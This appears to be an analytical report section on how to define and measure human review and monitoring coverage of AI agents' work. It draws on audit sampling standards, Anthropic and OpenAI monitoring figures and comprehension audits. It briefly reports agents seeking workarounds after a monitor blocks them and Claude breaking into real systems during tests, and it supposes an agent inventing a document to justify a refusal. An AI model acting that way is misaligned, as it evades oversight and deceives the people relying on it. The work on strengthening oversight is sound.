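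The offline monitors' flag rate is a percentage of transcripts, while the blocking system's rate is a percentage of actions, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the monitors catch 50 to 100 times as much. Suppose the agents produce a million transcripts with 50 actions in each. The system blocks 0.002% of those 50 million actions, or 1,000. If each block happens in a different transcript, the system has intervened in 0.1% of transcripts, which is about the same as the rate of flags.

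The share of transcripts with a block is lower if the blocks cluster. Pistillo and colleagues point out that agents often keep looking for a workaround after a monitor blocks one action. If each blocked agent is blocked ten times, the same 1,000 blocks fall in only 100 transcripts, or 0.01%. If transcripts contain 500 actions instead of 50, there are 10,000 blocks, which could affect up to 1% of transcripts. A block rate of 0.002% per action could therefore mean a per-transcript rate well below or well above the flag rate.

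Anthropic could put both percentages in the same unit by reporting the share of transcripts with at least one blocked action. A block and a flag would still be different events, and one suspicious action could cause both.

Two percentages with the same unit are not directly comparable if their criteria and populations differ. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, around 10 to 20 times the rate of the offline monitors. But that stage looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which can be innocent. The population also differed and included test runs, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that do part of another agent's task). Claude then reviewed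 all 9.2 million transcripts, and the search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

Even if a monitor's reading counts as inspection, the 100% figure for monitor coverage depends on the population and unit. Pistillo and colleagues note that it applies only to Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A blog commentary on the August risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists much lower rates elsewhere. The more thorough of two offline monitors, which reads the instructions as well as the model's output, sampled 25% of the most consequential tool calls from common coding agents. It sampled 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model could use tools, and 0.02% of the rest. At some point it received about half of all tokens from Anthropic's common agent software.

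Monitor coverage at one company was 100%, about 50%, 25% or 0.2%, depending on the platform, the monitor and the unit. The risk report covers February to July and the 100% figure is for August, so improved coverage could explain part of the difference. Average coverage is also a poor guide to where the danger is. According to the blog commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings were all in traffic the monitor sampled at 0.2%.

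### When the unit itself grows

Coverage can also stay the same while the size of the unit changes. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), an analysis of more than 400 companies by a software analytics firm, reports that the median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. DX describes this as nearly doubling, though the increase is 64%. It attributes the growth to AI tools, which tend to write more lines than people do. That is plausible, but the analysis compares only two dates, and the companies may have changed how they work in other ways.

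Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a month, all of the median size, and reviews 80 of them. Its coverage is 80% in both years. At 200 lines an hour, the speed McIntosh and colleagues used to identify hasty reviews, one review takes 13 minutes at the old median size and 22 minutes at the new one, so the monthly review time rises from about 18 hours to 29.

If the reviewers have no extra time, they must read about 330 lines an hour to finish, or stop partway through. A reviewer who still reads only 44 lines of each pull request will cover 49% of the team's lines instead of 80%. The team would still report 80% coverage by pull request in every case.

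Switching to lines would not necessarily reveal the problem. If a line counts as reviewed whenever somebody has approved the pull request containing it, and every pull request grows by 64%, then reviewed lines and total lines both grow by 64%, so coverage by line also stays at 80%. It would fall only if unreviewed pull requests grew faster than reviewed ones, or if the team recorded which lines people had read.

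The same drift could happen at the insurer without anyone changing the rules. If its agent started taking 50 actions on each claim instead of 25, the employee's 4 logs would contain 200 of 10,000 actions. Her coverage would still be 2% of actions and 50% of letters, but she would have twice as many actions to check.

Reporting the mean unit size alongside coverage would expose this kind of drift, including when a company causes it deliberately by combining small pieces of work into larger ones. The mean is more useful here than the median that DX reports, because a few enormous pull requests can add many hours of reading without changing the median. Recording how long people spend on each review would also help. If a team's pull requests have grown by 64% and its reviews still take 13 minutes, the team is probably reading less carefully than it used to.

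## Population and sampling unit in audit standards, applied to AI output

Financial auditors rarely check every entry in a company's accounts, so their standards have rules about what they may conclude from the ones they do check. International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530), which many countries have adopted, covers sampling. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, has its own sampling standard, AS 2315.

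### The auditors' definitions

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, publishes the British version of the international standard, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). The standard defines the population as the whole set of data that the auditor samples from and wants to reach a conclusion about. If the insurer draws its sample from a folder that holds only Monday's to Thursday's letters, it cannot present the result as the error rate for the week. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* similarly describes the population as the items that make up the account balance or class of transactions of interest.

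Sampling units are "the individual items constituting a population", such as invoices, or single pounds if the auditor samples by money value. Each must have some chance of selection.

Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than they would have reached by applying the same procedure to the whole population. The auditor might miss a serious problem or see one that isn't there. Auditors worry more about missing a problem, because a false alarm usually just leads to extra work.

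Larger samples reduce sampling risk, but they don't help if the auditor chooses the wrong procedure or fails to notice that a document is false. The PCAOB points out that auditors can make these mistakes even when they examine every item.

Both standards require a population that suits the purpose of the test. Letters are a suitable population for checking whether customers received correct decisions, but not for checking the agent's actions. The FRC also expects auditors to obtain evidence that the population is complete.

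### From the log to the outputs, and back

A sample drawn from a list cannot reveal what is missing from it. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that may have left some debts out of its books. An auditor will not find them by sampling the recorded debts. The auditor can instead sample payments the company made after the end of the period and check whether the debts those payments settled were in the books.

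The direction of the test matters in the same way for an AI agent. When the insurer's employee traces claims from the log to the letters and payments, she tests whether the logged work is sound. To test whether work is missing from the log, she starts from the letters or payments and looks for each one in the log. Suppose she takes 60 payments from the bank statement and cannot find 3 of them in the log. Her best estimate is that the log lacks 5% of the agent's payments, so the week's total of 5,000 actions is too low and any coverage figure based on it is too high.

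Payments cannot reveal a missing refusal, so she needs a different starting point for each kind of work.

| Question | Draw the sample from | Trace each item to |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the logged claims correctly? | Agent's log | Letters and payments |
| Does the log lack payments? | Bank statement | Agent's log |
| Does the log lack refusals? | Register of incoming claims | Agent's log |
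| Does the log lack file searches? | File system's own access records | Agent's log |

These tests work only if the starting list is independent of the log. If the agent's software writes both the log and the register of claims, one fault could remove a claim from both. The tests also cannot find work that nobody recorded as AI work, for example because an employee hid her use of AI.

If the employee draws a claim whose log has disappeared, she should not simply pick another. Under ISA 530, the auditor must count an item as an error if the planned check is impossible, for instance because the documents are lost, and there is no suitable alternative. The auditor may replace an item when the check does not apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque. For the insurer, that might be a claim the customer withdrew before the agent had decided anything.

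### Lots, items and two ways to count errors

Factory inspectors use terms that are helpful when one piece of work can contain several errors. The terms come from ISO 2859-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that also covers records and administrative procedures. The first edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1989), calls what an inspector examines a "unit of product", and the current edition calls it an "item". It can be an article, a length of material or an operation, and it need not be the unit in which the supplier sells the product.

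A lot is a collection of items that an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole after checking a sample from it. As far as practical, the items should be of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. The current edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and users must treat different processes separately. If the insurer gives its agent a new model on Wednesday night, it would be wise to treat the letters from before and after the change as two lots.

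ISO measures errors in two ways:

Per cent nonconforming = 100 × items with at least one error ÷ all items

Nonconformities per 100 items = 100 × total errors ÷ all items

Suppose the agent also writes 20 reports for the insurer's managers. One report contains nine errors, another contains one, and the other 18 have none. Two of the 20 reports (10%) are nonconforming, and the ten errors amount to 50 nonconformities per 100 reports. If ten reports had one error each, there would still be 50 nonconformities per 100 reports, but 50% of the reports would be nonconforming. A manager needs the percentage to decide how many reports to send back, and the number of errors to estimate the work of correcting them.

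If all nine errors in the bad report came from one wrong exchange rate, counting them separately would exaggerate how often the agent goes wrong. ISO's tables assume errors occur independently. Where one condition may have caused several errors, ISO suggests classifying each item only as conforming or not. That advice suits AI reports, because an agent that misreads a figure early on may repeat the error in a table, the summary and the recommendation. ISO also allows for classes of seriousness, so an inspector can count a wrong settlement amount separately from a misspelt street name.

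If a single long report counts as one item, the percentage of nonconforming items is almost uninformative, because one error makes it 100%. The reviewer could instead count each statement as an item. If 9 of 60 statements are wrong, 15% are nonconforming.

### A model population statement

Someone who reads "we reviewed 50% of letters" needs to know which letters the figure covers. The insurer could publish a statement like this one alongside it:

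> This figure covers every settlement letter our claims agent sent to a customer from Monday 2 November to Sunday 8 November 2026, local time. One letter is one sampling unit. The agent used the same model and instructions all week. We include letters that another agent drafted at the claims agent's request. We exclude letters that staff wrote without the agent, automatic acknowledgements and test letters. If the agent sent a letter again after a failed delivery, we count it once. We also exclude unsent drafts and runs that failed before the agent sent a letter, but we report the number of each separately. We took the list of letters from the mail server, not from the agent's log, and matched it with our register of incoming claims. The list contains 200 letters, one for each claim the agent settled.

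Other choices could be just as reasonable but would change the figure. If the agent had written 40 drafts that it never sent, including them in the population would lower coverage from 50% to 42% (100 of 240).

How to count retries depends on the unit. In a population of decisions, it makes sense to count a letter sent twice only once, because the customer has still received one decision. In a population of actions, each attempt should count because each can do harm. If the payment system times out and the agent tries again, for example, the customer may be paid twice. A population of actions should also include failed runs, since an agent can delete a file and then crash before it writes a letter.

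### What 60 letters and 4 logs can show

Suppose the employee draws 60 of the week's letters at random, checks them and finds no errors. If a share p of all letters were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be about (1 − p)^60. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of its letters are wrong. In a PCAOB example with the same numbers, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% deviation rate and finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low, but two or more deviations may make it unacceptably high.

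The formula assumes a very large population, but 60 letters are a substantial part of 200, so an exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit of 8 wrong letters, or 4%. Both limits assume that the employee recognises every error she reads. If she notices only half of the wrong letters, the 5% limit rises to about 10%.

The result is not evidence about the agent's actions, because the population contained only letters. The agent could have searched a customer's medical records without permission on every claim and still written 200 correct letters.

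Suppose the employee reads the complete logs of 4 claims to learn about actions, and finds nothing wrong in any of the 100 actions. If the actions were independent, the same formula would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3%. But actions in the same log are related, because an agent that opens the wrong policy at step 3 will probably get several later steps wrong too.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation between actions in the same log. A correlation of 0 means that an error in one action tells you nothing about the others, and 1 means that the actions in a log are either all right or all wrong. Let v be the variance of a single action, scored as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the correlation is 0.3, the variance of the number of errors in a 25-action log is

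25v + (25 × 24 × 0.3 × v) = 25v × (1 + 24 × 0.3) = 25v × 8.2

Independent actions would give 25v. The factor of 8.2 is called the design effect, and dividing the 100 actions by it gives the equivalent of about 12 independent actions. With no errors in 12, the upper limit on the error rate is about 22% instead of 3%.

She could learn more from 100 actions by spreading them over more logs. The table assumes that the logs, and the actions within them, are chosen at random and that she finds no errors.

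| Logs | Actions from each log | Design effect | Equivalent independent actions | Limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 8.2 | 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 45 | 6% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 3% |

But she often cannot judge an action without knowing what came before it. If judging one action meant reading half of its log on average, she would have to read about 1 million tokens for the 100 actions in the last row, compared with only 80,000 for the 4 complete logs.

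The 22% is also rough, because it assumes a correlation of 0.3, and 4 logs are too few to estimate the correlation well. If the employee chose those 4 claims because their letters looked odd, the calculation doesn't apply to the other claims.

An insurer that has already declared an error rate can test the declaration instead. Part 4 of the ISO 2859 series, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), is written for audits of this kind. ISO warns against using Part 1 for them, because it is designed for suppliers and buyers deciding whether to accept deliveries. In a Part 4 example close to the insurer's case, an organisation declares that at most 0.65% of its computer records of administrative transactions are faulty. The auditor draws 127 records from five business days, 25 or 26 from each, and the sample contradicts the declaration if three or more are faulty.

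This plan is lenient, because an organisation with a true rate of about 4.2%, more than six times the declared rate, would still have a 10% chance of passing. ISO therefore recommends cautious wording for a pass, such as saying that the auditors have "not, in this limited sample, found strong evidence" that the declaration is wrong.

### Where agent logs differ from ledgers

Rules made for accounts may not carry over to AI agents. Bookkeepers guard against missing records by entering each transaction in two accounts that must balance and by numbering invoices in sequence, so that a missing invoice leaves a gap. Many agent logs have no such safeguard, so if a developer forgets to connect a tool to the logging software, no imbalance or gap will reveal the omission. An agent's tasks can also differ from one another far more than invoices do.

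Auditors test a ledger's completeness against outside sources. To handle variety among items, they stratify the population, dividing it into groups of similar items and sampling each group. The FRC allows auditors to project a group's results only to that group.

Suppose 30 of the insurer's 200 claims involve injuries. A random sample of 60 letters would include about 9 of these. Even if all 9 were correct, as many as 7 of the 30 could be wrong at the same 95% confidence. The employee could instead read all 30 injury letters and a random 30 of the other 170. The insurer would then have no sampling risk on the injury claims, and if she found no errors in the other letters she read, at most 14 of the 170 (8%) could be wrong at the same confidence. The PCAOB recommends this approach for items where the auditor judges that no sampling risk is acceptable.

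This answer is largely convincing for letters, payments and claims, because banks, mail servers and customers keep records that the agent doesn't control. It is weaker for actions. If the agent reads a file and no other system records the access, there is nothing to compare the log with. Stratification also requires someone to know the relevant groups in advance. The insurer sorts claims by type when they arrive, but a general-purpose assistant may receive requests that nobody has classified.

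The cause of an error in a sample can also matter more than the error rate. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of each deviation, and notes that an irregularity ordinarily has broader implications than an honest error. If one of the 4 logs showed the agent inventing a document to justify a refusal, the insurer should search every claim for the same behaviour, however low the error rate.

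### Recent guidance on AI output

Audit bodies have begun to publish guidance on AI, much of it about the tools auditors themselves use. According to RSM (2026), an international network of audit firms, neither the PCAOB nor the international standard-setter had issued a binding standard specific to AI by mid-2026. The most detailed guidance so far is probably the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March.

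The FRC suggests that audit firms test a tool's outputs before release, using ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of other cases and cases that probe known weaknesses. Firms may test it again after an update that materially alters its performance, which fits ISO's rule about separate processes. The guidance leaves sample size and any minimum share of outputs reviewed to professional judgement, so a firm could follow it closely and still have no coverage figure to report.

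Some audit firms want to stop sampling. Alkan (2026), in *Audit's not-so-secret agents*, quotes KPMG's head of audit innovation on moving towards analysing entire populations of data. The FRC cautions that when an AI procedure covers a whole population, its findings about each item may be less conclusive than those from traditional audit work. Completeness also remains a concern, and *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, from California's society of accountants (CalCPA), tells auditors to obtain evidence that the company data they feed into automated tools is accurate and complete.

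In one of the FRC's examples, an AI tool gives every contract a risk score, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. The FRC calls these contracts a sample, but the ones below the threshold have no chance of selection, so under the definition in ISA 530 the auditor cannot project the results to them. For those contracts, the firm relies on its earlier testing of the tool and on other audit procedures. Likewise, the flagged transcripts that people review at Anthropic cannot show how often something goes wrong in the millions that the monitors do not flag.

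The FRC also distinguishes "review", which means checking a tool's final outputs, from "oversight", which includes checking an agent's intermediate outputs and authorising its next steps. In those terms, reading the insurer's letters is review, while reading the logs is closer to oversight.

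## What counts as inspected

So far, an inspected unit has mostly been a letter or log that the insurer's employee read, but reading is only one kind of attention. She might approve a letter without opening it, or work out a settlement herself before looking at the agent's figure.

### A ladder of human attention

The kinds of attention can be roughly ordered from least to most demanding. The example so far specifies only what the employee reads. To illustrate the other kinds, suppose her software lists all 200 letters in a queue. She opens 120, reads 100 to the end and approves the whole queue with one click. For 3 of the 4 claims whose complete logs she reads, she also compares the agent's account with the policy and the customer's evidence. She calculates one of those settlements herself. When a colleague questions her about the week's claims, she can explain two of them.

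| Rung | What the person does | Evidence that could prove it | Claims in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Receives the work in a queue or inbox | Delivery record | 200 (100%) |
| Opened | Opens the file | Access log with name and time | 120 (60%) |
| Approved | Signs or clicks a button | Approval record tied to one person | 200 (100%) |
| Read in full | Reads every word | Time spent, and notes on details from throughout the text | 100 by letter (50%), 4 by log (2%) |
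| Checked against sources | Compares the work with original documents | Access log for the documents, and a note of what she compared | 3 (1.5%) |
| Reproduced | Reaches the result independently | Her own working, dated before she saw the agent's | 1 (0.5%) |
| Understood | Explains the work without help | Her answers to questions she had not seen | 2 (1%) |

Software can record the first three rungs automatically, although the records prove only that somebody used her account. Reading is harder to prove. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word letter takes 75 seconds and a 15,000-word log takes about an hour. If she had the letter open for only five seconds, she didn't read it, but ten minutes wouldn't prove that she did, because she may have been doing something else. The higher rungs leave evidence only if somebody creates it.

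Work can reach a higher level of review without passing the lower ones. The employee approved 80 letters she never opened, so a company that reports approvals should also report how many of them came after the reviewer opened the work.

A rung also means little unless the reader knows which material it applies to, so the table gives two figures for "Read in full". An AI-written summary of each log would add a third figure, which would have its own problems.

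### Cargo that nobody opens

US port security law has separate words for several of these rungs. Congress enacted the definitions in 2006, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*). Screening is a "visual or automated review of information about goods", such as the shipping documents. A scan uses imaging equipment, radiation detectors or both to capture data about a container. In a search, officers open the container, unload it and look at the contents.

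The definition of a scan requires only that equipment capture the data, not that anyone look at the image. "Inspection" is a broader term for the whole process by which US customs assesses goods, which "may include" screening, an examination with imaging technology or a search. Someone who learns that customs inspected a container therefore can't tell whether anyone opened it.

Officials must screen every container that arrives from abroad at a US seaport, and must scan or search any that they identify as high-risk, according to PolicyRisk's *Screening and Scanning of Cargo Containers*. Suppose 1,000 containers arrive and officials identify 50 as high-risk from the paperwork. They scan 45 of these and open the other 5. They have screened 100% of the containers, scanned 4.5% and searched 0.5%. The law separately bars containers that a foreign port didn't scan before loading, but ports could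 scan every container without opening any.

AI companies could use a similar vocabulary. OpenAI's automated monitoring of tens of millions of trajectories resembles screening or scanning, and the word "monitored" alone doesn't show how many of them a person opened.

### Real and unreal tax audits

The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has argued that the IRS defines "audit" too narrowly. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *"Real" vs. "Unreal" Audits and Why This Distinction Matters* describes a "real" audit as an examination of a taxpayer's books and records by post, at an IRS office or at the taxpayer's home or business. "Unreal" audits include corrections of arithmetic, checks of identity and wages, and a programme that matches tax returns against other documents.

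In fiscal year 2016, the IRS conducted just over a million "real" audits, for an official audit rate of 0.7%. It also conducted about 8.5 million "unreal" audits. Including them raises the rate to over 6%.

The Advocate asked the IRS to include unreal audits in its published rate, and the IRS refused. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #4*, the IRS replied that coverage should include only contacts that the tax code treats as examinations, and that it already published a separate coverage figure for the document-matching programme. The Advocate answered that an audit should generally include any examination that requires the taxpayer to provide documents. Applied strictly, that test would probably give a third rate between the other two, because the IRS can correct an arithmetic error without asking for documents.

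The IRS classifies a contact by what its own staff examine, while the Advocate classifies it by what the taxpayer has to do. The label matters to taxpayers because people in real audits can generally appeal to an independent office and are protected against repeat examinations, while people in unreal audits often have neither right. But the combined 6% is hard to interpret as a measure of scrutiny because it adds computer matching of forms to examinations of a company's books. Two separately named rates would be more informative than either one alone, if the IRS gave them equal prominence.

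The IRS reported the narrow figure, which made it appear to check less than it did. The insurer has an incentive to report the broad figure instead, to reassure its regulator.

### Meaningful human involvement

Under data protection law, a person's ability to affect the outcome matters more than how much she reads. Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice interpreted in the SCHUFA case, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. EU data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review" (recounted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If a reviewer automatically approves every score, the decision still falls within Article 22.

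Some automated decisions get no human review. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million over software that deactivated drivers' accounts without human review from 2018 to 2022, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). Uber has appealed. Cases in which a person took only a cursory look are harder to classify.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggested a test for human review in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers need the authority to override the system and confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The condition about genuine assessment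 is essential, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree with it nearly every time.

The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases qualify.

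The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An opportunity to intervene is close to the bottom rung of the ladder. If the insurer's employee could have stopped any letter in her queue, all 200 claims would meet that standard, including the 80 whose letters she never opened.

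The ICO is preparing more detailed rules for other organisations. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft from March, will inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, reviewers should, under the draft, have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement, because it happens before there is a particular decision to influence. The insurer therefore couldn't claim that its staff had inspected every settlement just because they wrote the agent's instructions.

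Whether a review counts also depends on when it happens. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, a review that someone can request after a solely automated decision. If the agent sends its letters before the employee reads them, her reading is not involvement in the decisions under the UK rules, however careful it is. She may still find errors that the insurer can correct, so the insurer could reasonably count the letters as inspected in a report on quality. But it couldn't use the same count to show that people took part in the decisions.

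Organisations seem to struggle with these distinctions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

For its own figure, the insurer could adopt a definition that covers the material, the rung, the timing and the reviewer's authority:

A claim counts as inspected if, before the letter goes out, a trained claims handler with the power to change the decision has compared it with the policy and the customer's evidence.

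At most 3 of the 200 claims meet this definition, which gives coverage of 1.5%.

### How software projects count review

In software, the usual evidence of review is an approval. Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), rates how well open-source projects follow security practices. As of its May 2024 documentation, its code-review check covers about the last 30 changes to a project. A change passes if somebody approved it on GitHub, or if different people committed and merged it, which Scorecard calls implicit review. The check also accepts labels and approval records from some other review tools.

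Scorecard deducts 7 of a project's 10 points for one unreviewed human change and the other 3 for a second. A project that reviewed 28 of its last 30 human changes (93%) therefore scores zero, the same as one that reviewed none. This suits a security check, since an attacker needs only one unreviewed change, but nobody can work out a project's coverage from its score.

The check deducts only 3 points in total for unreviewed changes by bots, however many there are, and gives no verdict if all the recent changes came from bots. That probably made sense when most bots did routine work such as updating version numbers, but a coding agent can write an entire feature. If the agent works through a bot account, the project loses 3 points for ten unreviewed changes, but if a developer submits the same ten changes from her own account, it presumably loses all 10.

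Scorecard does not count reviews by bots, including AI, because they give no confidence that a second person understands the change if its author becomes unavailable. That reason concerns the top rung of the ladder, but the check accepts evidence from the "approved" rung. A developer can satisfy the check by merging a colleague's change without opening it, and would then not understand the change if the colleague left. Scorecard acknowledges that reviewers may miss problems, collude with an attacker or be the author using a second account.

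### Whether review by another AI counts

Whether to count AI reviews as inspection can matter more than any other choice. In the GitHub data that Duma and colleagues studied, excluding AI reviews cut coverage by more than half.

Kerner reports a survey by the engineering publication LeadDev in which 47% of respondents said their organisations have agents review their own code, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. At least 29% therefore said both. An organisation in that group could correctly report its review coverage with or without the AI reviews. Only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

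The manual reviews also vary in depth. When asked how well reviewers understand the code, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If respondents could give only one answer, at most 31% claimed anything more thorough. CodeRabbit, the survey's sponsor, sells AI code review and benefits if human reviewers appear overstretched, though these answers don't reflect especially well on its customers.

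There is a reasonable case for counting AI review. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, which few people have time to do, and it may find errors that a tired person would miss. CodeRabbit's chief executive says that most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review. If review were only meant to find defects, and an AI found more than people did, it would be odd not to count its reviews.

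Review coverage is meant to show how much people have inspected, and an AI review leaves people no better informed about the work. An agent that checks its own work may also repeat its mistakes. If it misreads a policy as excluding flood damage, it will probably find nothing wrong with a letter refusing a flood claim. A different model might catch that error, which makes its review better than self-review, but it still isn't human review.

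In the same survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This checking covers only the flagged work. If an AI reviews 100 pull requests and flags 20, and a developer checks every flag, AI coverage is 100% and human coverage is at most 20%, or less if the developer looks only at the flagged lines. It makes sense to report both percentages but never add them.

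### Comprehension audits

The strictest proposal tests for the highest level of inspection. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand it.

The unit is the "contribution", a meaningful piece of research or development that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how a company trains its models. Purpose and effect define a contribution, not size, so one may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. At the insurer, the equivalent would be the rule the agent uses to identify fraud, rather than any single claim.

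The audit resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. The auditors study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so the team has no time to cram. In the meeting, which lasts up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to analyse it or produce answers. Team members must also disclose anything they learned only after making the contribution.

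For each important aspect of the contribution, at least one member of the team must be able to answer questions, but no single person has to know everything. The standard requires deep knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the process the team followed, and good familiarity with the results. It doesn't require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble with that. If a team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution until the team has filled the gap in its knowledge.

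Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software tests different versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every pull request and all the tests passed. The team explains the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the team leader wrongly says the software excludes it from the ranking. The software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has already happened. The team fails despite 100% review coverage by pull request.

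In a second fictional case, an engineer can explain what he did about an odd test result, including that he never found its cause. He passes despite his flawed analysis because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether it is right.

#### How many audits a company would need

The formula applied earlier to a sample of 60 letters works for audits too. If a share f of contributions would fail, the number of random audits needed for a probability d of finding at least one failure is

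n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise them. If a company made 1,000 contributions in a quarter and understanding was missing in 250 of them, 17 audits would almost certainly find at least one failure, although they would cover only 1.7% of the work. One failure would not show how widespread the problem was, but Bodkin and colleagues intend it to trigger closer scrutiny.

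Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That is about 45 auditor hours per contribution, so no company could inspect everything this way. No AI company has tried the method yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature.

#### Fewer comments per line

To see whether human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues examined merged pull requests in 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before they could detect any use of coding agents, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a human account other than the author's reviewed it within eight weeks.

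By that definition, coverage hardly changed for most developers. It stayed near 80% for pull requests with no detectable AI use, and in June 2026 it was 71% for those with detectable use. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more contributors. But coverage fell from about 50% to 20% for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, though only to 44% in repositories active throughout.

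The comment rate fell much more. In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on pull requests with no detectable AI use and 1.44 on those with detectable use. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

The published totals show that longer pull requests account for most of the drop in comments per line. The average reviewed pull request without detectable AI use grew from about 366 lines to 603, while average comments fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Comments fell by 24% per pull request and 54% per line. Pull requests with detectable AI use got slightly more comments each, about 1.11, but averaged 772 lines. Reviewers are leaving slightly fewer comments on much larger changes, and the review rate doesn't reflect this.

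Fewer comments per line need not mean less careful reading. The line counts include software-generated files that nobody would normally comment on, and the comment counts leave out reviewers' summaries. The code may also have become cleaner. AI use is detected from traces such as labels in the code's history, so some "non-AI" pull requests must contain AI-written code. Open-source projects may also differ from AI companies' private work. Bodkin and colleagues would use such figures only to decide where to look more closely.

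### Whether approval without understanding is review

Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They state this more than they argue for it, but the argument would have to go something like this:

1. A company asks a person to review work so that she can stop it if it is wrong.
2. She can do that, other than by luck, only if she can tell wrong work from right.
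3. She can tell them apart only if she understands what the work does and why.
4. If she doesn't understand it, she would have approved it either way, so her approval is no evidence that the work is right.
5. A coverage figure should count only attention that provides such evidence, so it should not count her approval.

The third premise is too strong. The insurer's employee can see that a payment is going to the wrong person without understanding how the agent valued the roof. A programmer can run tests on code she couldn't explain, and a computer can verify a proof that no reader has followed. So approval without understanding can be some evidence about errors that a person can notice in other ways. The argument holds for other errors, such as the unfinished run in the fictional team's software.

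A broader objection is that few reviews of human work would meet this standard either. Managers sign reports they have only skimmed. In the Qt project, McIntosh and colleagues found components in which most changes had no approval except their author's. Even before coding agents were common, people merged more than a fifth of the ordinary pull requests in the GitHub study without a review from anyone else. If a review counted only when the reviewer understood the work, coverage of human work might also fall close to zero, and the figure could no longer show whether AI work gets less scrutiny.

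This is a good reason not to define every coverage figure by the top rung. It is less of a problem for comprehension audits, because they question the people responsible for the work, who for human work include the author. If a reviewer only skims a colleague's code, there is usually still one person who knows how it works, though people do copy code they don't understand, and authors leave. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would give a team about two months to regain the knowledge after an expert leaves.

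If an agent made a decision, there may never have been anyone who could explain it. A claims handler who settled a claim by hand could usually have explained the decision to the customer, even if her manager only glanced at the letter before signing it. Now the employee approves the agent's letters after a similar glance, and nobody at the insurer can explain the decisions on 198 of the week's 200 claims.

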